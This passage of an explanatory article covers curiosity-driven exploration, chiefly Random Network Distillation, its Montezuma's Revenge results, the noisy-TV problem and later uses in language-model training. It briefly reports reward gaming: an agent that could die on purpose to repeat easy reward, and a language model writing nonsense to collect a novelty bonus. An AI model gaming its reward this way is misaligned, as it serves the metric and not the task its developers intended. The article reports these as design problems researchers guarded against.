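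A human experiment that more closely resembled the television in the maze gave a less flattering result. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed 57 people who moved through a network of pictures by clicking on discs. At one point in the network, a disc led to one of 50 pictures at random. From each of these, two discs led to another random picture and the third led back. Participants had to find a goal five times and knew there were three, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The experiment made two of the goals practically unreachable, so each person kept finding the same one.

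People whose goal was worth 2 francs kept returning to the random pictures, and their searches got no shorter over the later rounds. Some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also went back, though there was nothing better to find. Poor memory doesn't obviously explain this, since 30 of the 57 could reconstruct the whole path from the dead ends to the last picture before the goal. A model that rewards seeing rarely seen pictures matched their choices better than models that reward surprise or information gain.

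These results conflict less with those of Ten and colleagues than they may seem to. The random monsters offered little except wrong guesses, while the random part of the network kept showing people pictures they had rarely seen, much as changing channels does. The 2-franc group also had good reason to search at first, because the researchers had told them more valuable goals existed.

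## Random Network Distillation and Montezuma's Revenge

Most of the remedies described so far keep a model that predicts what comes next and try to remove the noise from its error. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) instead gives the agent a prediction problem whose answer does not depend on chance.

### How the reward works

Random Network Distillation (RND) uses two networks besides the policy. The first, the target f, turns an observation into a list of numbers. Its weights are random and never change. The second, the predictor f̂, receives the same observation and trains to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent collects. After each action, the agent's reward is the squared difference between the two outputs on the observation it has just reached:

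rₜ = ‖f̂(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Suppose the target turns the picture of a new room into (0.6, −0.3) and the predictor outputs (0.1, 0.1). The differences are 0.5 and −0.4, so the reward, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.41. After training on more pictures of the room, the predictor might output (0.5, −0.3), and the reward falls to 0.01. The target's outputs have no meaning in the game and only have to depend on the picture, as with the random features in the 54-environment study. The predictor becomes accurate on pictures like those it has trained on and stays inaccurate on others, so the reward works like a rough visit count for images.

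Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed. The more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the lower the predictor's error on new images of that digit. The test also showed that ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy of the target. This answers an objection to the method, because a perfect copy would have no error anywhere, even in rooms the agent had never seen, and the reward would vanish.

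The paper lists four sources of prediction error and argues that RND removes two of them.

| Source | Why the error is high | With RND |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The predictor has seen few similar examples | Remains, and provides the useful reward |
| Randomness | The correct answer varies by chance | Removed, because the target always gives the same output for the same picture |
| Unsuitable model | The predictor lacks information or is too simple | Removed, because the predictor sees everything the target sees and can have the same design |
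| Learning dynamics | Training fails to find the best predictor available | Remains |

The target network's weights are frozen, so it cannot adapt to the scale of its input. If the pixels vary little, its outputs barely change and carry little information about the observation. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract each pixel's running average, divide by its running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5.

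"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also changed how PPO, the training algorithm, estimates future reward. PPO normally trains one value function, which estimates the total future reward (the return) from the agent's current state. The RND agent estimates the returns from the score and the curiosity reward separately and adds them, so each can have its own discount factor. The best setting was 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for curiosity, so a score reward 500 steps away counts for 61% of its value and a curiosity reward at that distance for less than 1%.

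Separate estimates also allow the curiosity return to continue into the next game after the agent dies, as in the 54-environment study, while the score return stops at the end of the game. If the score return continued too, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. Using two estimates did not help by itself, since a single estimate did slightly better when both returns stopped at the end of the game.

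OpenAI wrote that details like these made the difference between an agent that never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and one that could pass the first level.

### Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, with keys to collect, doors to open and many ways to die. Even with perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent acting at random finds the first key about once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room about once in a few million.

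Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses. To prevent this, Burda and colleagues used sticky actions, where each step has a 0.25 probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing its new one.

The first agents, trained on the RND reward alone, consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a top score of 6,700 at some point, because picking up keys and opening doors led to new places. They did not keep scoring at that level, because the same actions became familiar. Matusch and colleagues' curiosity-only agents scored nothing in this game, but they trained on far fewer frames than the 1.97 billion used here.

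The researchers then added the game's score to the reward and tested six Atari games in which points are rare.

| Game | RND | PPO alone | Forward-model curiosity | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
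| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, though in Private Eye it scored only about an eighth of the human average. In Venture it did far better than PPO alone, but so did forward-model curiosity. In the other three games it made little difference.

The forward-model agent was a close control because it used random features and Burda and colleagues kept the rest of the method the same. In Montezuma's Revenge, they saw this agent move back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, sticky actions made it impossible to know whether the agent's next step would take it across. If the next picture shows the old room with probability ¾ and the new one with probability ¼, the best prediction lies a quarter of the way from the old room's features to the new room's. Its expected squared error is 3D/16, where D is the squared distance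 between the two rooms' features, and this error stays the same however often the agent returns. D can be large because two rooms can look very different.

The agent had encountered the noisy-TV problem in an ordinary game. RND avoids this problem at the boundary between rooms because it does not predict which room comes next. After enough visits, the images of both rooms are familiar, and neither produces much intrinsic reward.

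The score of 400 is lower than PPO got without curiosity, so the bonus hurt performance. Its size probably mattered too. Forward-model curiosity averaged 2,505 in this game in the 54-environment study's small test, where the curiosity reward had a weight of only 0.01. In the run that scored 400, the weights were 1 for curiosity and 2 for the game score.

RND's best result came from a separate experiment that ran 32 parallel copies of the game for 1.6 billion frames. One of its ten runs visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and scored 17,500, while the ten runs averaged 7,570. With 1,024 copies the average rose to 10,070, and each run found between 20 and 22 rooms. In these larger experiments, the researchers discarded part of the predictor's training data so that the predictor would not learn faster than before, which gave the policy more experience to learn from before each new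 reward faded.

Once the agents had collected the points they knew how to get, they also often played near things that could kill them, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments keep earning a reward because they are hard to reach and survive, and so stay rare in the agent's experience. Because the reward comes from rarity, making the target deterministic does not remove it.

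RND also didn't teach the agent to plan ahead. The level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, which means giving up the immediate points for opening them. The curiosity reward for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the agent passed the level only when it happened to have two keys left.

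OpenAI presented RND as the first method to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It noted that an anonymous paper submitted at the same time also did so, but by a smaller margin. Go-Explore, a method published by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues in 2019, soon broke the record, and *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* credits it with 400,000 points. Go-Explore first searches for high-scoring runs and then trains a policy to imitate them.

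### Is RND immune to the noisy-TV problem?

OpenAI wrote that a deterministic target and a predictor with the same architecture make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". The argument is good when the television has a limited number of channels. If it has 30 pictures, the predictor can learn the target's output for all 30, and the agent then gets almost no exploration bonus for changing channels, even though the next channel is still random.

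Fresh static is harder for RND because the agent could watch it for a whole training run without seeing the same frame twice. Even a tiny screen of 200 black or white pixels has about 10⁶⁰ possible pictures. The target network gives a fixed output for each one, so the error is learnable in principle, but the reward fades only if training on old static makes the predictor accurate on new static. RND's design doesn't guarantee this, and the fourth source of error, a failure of training, could also keep the reward high. In Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test, RND's coverage fell by more than a third when the agent could call up random observations.

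Bhaskara and Wang tested the claim more directly in a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The patterns are fixed in one half of the grid and random on every visit in the other. The agent moves one cell at a time, while a model learns to predict the pattern from the agent's position. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the fixed half. The table gives averages over five runs, and lower is better.

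| How the agent chose its moves | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error as reward | 7.11 |
| RND, seeing the pixels | 6.84 |
| RND, seeing the agent's position | 2.22 |
| At random | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise baseline | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

When RND received the pixels as input, the agent was drawn to the random half and did almost as badly as an agent rewarded for plain prediction error. The noise could not affect RND if its input was only the position, but the agent then had no reason to prefer the half where there was something to learn, and its small lead over random movement is well within the spread between runs. An agent playing Atari gets only the picture, so the pixel version is closer to how Burda and colleagues used RND.

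The learned noise baseline comes from an additional network, the critic. After each step, the model trains on the pattern it has just seen, and the critic learns to predict how much error remains. The agent's reward is the model's error before that training minus the critic's estimate. In a random cell, a trained model's error and the critic's estimate are both about 7.07, so the reward is close to zero. In a fixed cell that the model has not learned yet, the error is higher than the critic's estimate, so the reward is positive. Estimating a cell's remaining error is easier than predicting its pattern, and the critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true level after only 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 70.9% of its time in the fixed half, compared with 52.8% for RND with positions.

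This is a very small test. The grid has 900 cells and no walls, so even an agent moving at random soon wanders into the fixed half. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried their method on Atari or in 3-D environments. The test still shows that RND is not immune in general. How often the problem would arise in a realistic environment depends on how much fresh noise the agent can find there.

### Does the reward need to measure novelty?

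*Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?* (Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal, an undated preprint that cites work from April 2023) questions the usual explanation for RND's success, which is that its reward measures how new a place is. In the paper's simple grid world, the RND reward sometimes rose during training in places the agent had already visited. An agent moving at random could also collect more RND reward than the agent trained to maximise it. At episode 20, for example, the random agent collected 21.50 and the trained agent 0.62.

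The low reward in the second finding is partly a sign that the method is working, because the predictor has just trained on the places where the trained agent goes. But the finding also shows that the policy is always pursuing a reward that has since changed.

Mahankali and colleagues then replaced RND with a reward that does not measure novelty at all:

rₜ = γΦ(xₜ₊₁) − Φ(xₜ)

Here Φ is an untrained network that gives each observation a random number. The agent gains reward by moving to an observation with a higher number and loses reward by moving to one with a lower number, so with γ close to 1, going in a circle earns almost nothing. The researchers occasionally redrew the network's last layer, which changed where the agent was drawn.

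They tested this on 13 Atari games in which RND had clearly beaten PPO, using a scale on which PPO scores 0 and RND scores 1. The random reward scored 0.73 overall and beat RND in seven games, including Venture. Without the periodic redrawing it scored 0.37. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored only 0.22, and in Road Runner −0.80, well below PPO. Seven out of 13 is a narrow majority, but the result suggests that in many games a bonus helps mainly by disrupting the agent's routine. Montezuma's Revenge seems to need something closer to a real measure of novelty.

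The three researchers and two colleagues developed the idea further in a conference paper, *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024). Their method draws a new random reward at the start of each run and gives the policy an input identifying that reward. On average across 57 Atari games, the method did better than both RND and PPO, while RND did slightly worse than PPO. The method again brought no improvement in Montezuma's Revenge.

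Other researchers had already doubted that success in this one game would carry over to others. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) combined several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained each combination for 200 million frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND reached about 5,000 points, far more than epsilon-greedy exploration but no more than a 2016 bonus based on approximate visit counts. In the other games with rare rewards, the bonuses generally did no better than epsilon-greedy.

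In Venture, the benefit of RND depended on the learning algorithm. With PPO, RND had raised the average score from 0 to 1,859. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, the expanded version of the study, reports that with Rainbow, epsilon-greedy exploration averaged 1,460 after 50 million frames and RND averaged 1,435. It suggests a possible reason, which is that Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most informative parts more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus that sends the agent back to it.

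The comparison is somewhat unfair to RND because Ali Taïga and colleagues used only its reward, without the other techniques in the original paper. They acknowledge that those techniques were critical to RND's performance, but point out that the same techniques might help the other bonuses too. When the researchers extended training to 1 billion frames, RND improved further in Montezuma's Revenge, but the bonuses gained little in the other games with rare rewards.

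### RND in language models

Researchers have since applied RND to language models. These models are often trained on mathematics by having them write many solutions, checking the final answers with a program and reinforcing the correct ones. This can make the solutions increasingly alike. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) added an RND bonus for solutions that were unfamiliar, as measured on the model's internal activity. They gave it only for correct answers, because a bonus for every answer encouraged the model to write nonsense, which can be varied endlessly.

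Even with this restriction, adding the bonus directly made the solutions more varied but slightly less accurate, and the model did worse on tests of general knowledge. Punjwani and Goldblum therefore trained a separate explorer with the bonus for 200 updates. A second copy of the model learned from up to 500 of the explorer's correct solutions, then trained for 100 updates without any bonus. In mathematics, this copy beat a model trained in the standard way for 1,200 updates.

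The same prediction error can also be used to penalize unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model write up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, while a second model scored them and picked the best. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with all 512 answers, because a larger pool contained more unusual answers that scored well but were wrong. Yu and colleagues trained a predictor on typical answers and subtracted its error from each answer's score, which raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%.

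The predictor learned to match the scoring model's internal features. With a random target instead, as in the original RND, accuracy when picking from 512 answers reached at most 74.9%. Ignoring the scores and picking the answer with the lowest prediction error gave 80.3%, so most of the gain came from avoiding unusual answers.
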